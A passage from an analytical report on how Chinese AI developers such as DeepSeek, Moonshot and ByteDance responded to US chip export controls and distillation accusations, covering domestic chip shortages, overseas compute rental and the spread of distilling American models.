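The blocked shipment would therefore have amounted to more than half of what Chinese companies were renting abroad. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing had obstructed sales, and Washington's conditions had also complicated them.

### Chinese chips and rented chips

Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips, but they have had much more success running models on them than training models with them. A company running a model to answer users' requests can spread the work over many small groups of chips, so it loses only a few answers if one group fails. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a faulty chip can hold up the whole job, and the software that coordinates the chips matters as much as their speed.

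DeepSeek's own record fits this difference. In August 2025 it said that V3.1 used a number format designed for Chinese chips that were about to be released. When it released an experimental version of V3.2 the next month, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, had software ready to run it. But the press had reported in August that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training after an attempt to train on Huawei's failed. The traces in V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia hardware the following year.

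DePue's results also pointed to Nvidia chips at the other Chinese companies whose models he could read. The results may overstate Nvidia's share, because his method might not be able to read models trained on Huawei chips.

Performance was part of the problem. In late 2025 the best Chinese chips could beat the H20 but not the H200, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, December 12, 2025* (2025). ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba has since announced the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. This is the company's own claim, and it compares the chip only with Chinese rivals.

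The shortage of Chinese chips was at least as serious a problem. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. If these figures are right, DeepSeek could not have switched entirely to Chinese chips in 2026 even if it had wanted to.

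Chinese companies filled much of the gap by renting computing power overseas. Wang estimates that overseas data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress had expected rented capacity to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, nearly triple the level a year earlier. Chinese companies had been increasing their use of foreign data centres since the first controls in 2022, long before the allegations against DeepSeek.

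Several Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad days before BIS released its rule because they expected the Megaspeed scandal to bring new limits, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The publicity seems to have quickly led them to seek more American computing power, the opposite of what Washington wanted.

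The rule immediately led two of Nvidia's server partners to suspend deliveries in Southeast Asia, and banks to pause work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Kok and colleagues report that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they may have to rent from larger Chinese rivals. DeepSeek's position is less clear, because it mostly runs its own data centres but still needs new chips.

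### The spread of distillation

Distillation became more common in China after the accusations began, and companies got better at it. For a story published on 17 November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that distillation had been mostly confined to academic experiments but was now in mainstream industrial use. Companies had developed software to automate the work and employed specialists to prepare the training material.

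Three of the papers, all described by AsiaOne, give a sense of the range:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train a model from Alibaba.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce and refine material in languages other than Chinese for smaller models.
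- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used plans written by GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

The first paper came out before OpenAI accused DeepSeek, so the growth began before the accusation's publicity. The third used a model that was almost two years old by then, so published work like this is poor evidence about secret efforts to copy the newest American models. The number of documents can also rise because more companies are working on AI.

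The researchers named their American teacher models in print, which suggests they did not fear exposure. Some military researchers did too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. Perhaps they did not think the practice was shameful, or assumed American companies could do little about it.

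Companies had a financial reason to keep distilling. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because they could get repeated use out of one expensive query. The Chinese government also encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, although its documents do not tell companies to use American models. A company could follow that policy by distilling a Chinese model into a smaller one, without breaching anyone's terms.

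ByteDance is an exception. In 2023 its founder banned researchers from distilling rivals' models, according to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026). Anthropic has not accused the company, and its Doubao model was one of the few that showed little sign of distillation in the 2025 study of models' identities. The ban came before the accusations, so it is not evidence that public exposure deters distillation. It may have hurt ByteDance, since smaller Chinese developers have overtaken its best models and the policy has caused intense debate inside the company.

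### Deterrence, adaptation or an existing course

There is little sign that exposure led Chinese developers to give up conduct involving chips or distillation that they could have continued. DeepSeek did change its data practices in South Korea, but a regulator there had asked for specific changes and could affect its access to the market. OpenAI reported more distillation a year after its first accusation, and Moonshot reportedly moved on to Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

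Moonshot's move, the rush to rent chips and perhaps DeepSeek's silence about V4's hardware are better evidence of adaptation. But Moonshot was adapting to technical barriers, and the companies that rushed to rent chips were preparing for a new rule. Only DeepSeek's silence looks like a possible response to publicity, and DeepSeek also had ordinary commercial reasons to stay silent.

China's general course was mostly set before 2025. The government created its national chip investment fund in 2014, Chinese companies turned to foreign data centres after the 2022 controls, and Liang was already complaining in 2024 that he could not get enough advanced chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells would itself show a "massive shortfall" of Chinese chips. A developer with too few chips has good reasons to rent computing power, distil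 other companies' models and possibly smuggle chips, whether or not it is under scrutiny. The chip shortage accounts for more of the evidence than the other two explanations, though it does not explain why DeepSeek became less open when it did.

The effects of American controls and Beijing's industrial policy are hard to separate. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that tighter restrictions add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips. The blocked H200s provide limited evidence of the effect of Beijing's own policy. Imports of 600,000 of the chips had been arranged, so demand was presumably strong, but Beijing blocked them. Without that intervention, Chinese companies would probably have bought more from Nvidia.

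Anthropic and OpenAI have better evidence but have not published it. They could show weekly volumes of suspicious traffic before and after each accusation, with the dates on which they closed accounts. A fall that began with the publicity, before any accounts closed, would suggest deterrence. Stable volumes spread over more disguised accounts would suggest concealment. Steady growth among accused and unaccused companies alike would suggest that publicity made little difference. The latest measures make the effect of publicity harder to isolate, because The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Washington and the American AI companies tightening access to chips and models at about the same time.

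The dates on DeepSeek's orders to Huawei and on any foreign rental contracts would show whether it changed its chip plans after an accusation. Outsiders can also use DePue's method to test for concealment. If Chinese models begun after he published it on 12 November 2026 no longer have the Blackwell pattern, but contracts or leaks show that their developers still train on Blackwells, that would be good evidence of concealment. Moonshot's K3.1-Pro came out that month with the pattern, but it isn't evidence either way, because Moonshot must have created its starting values before the method was public.
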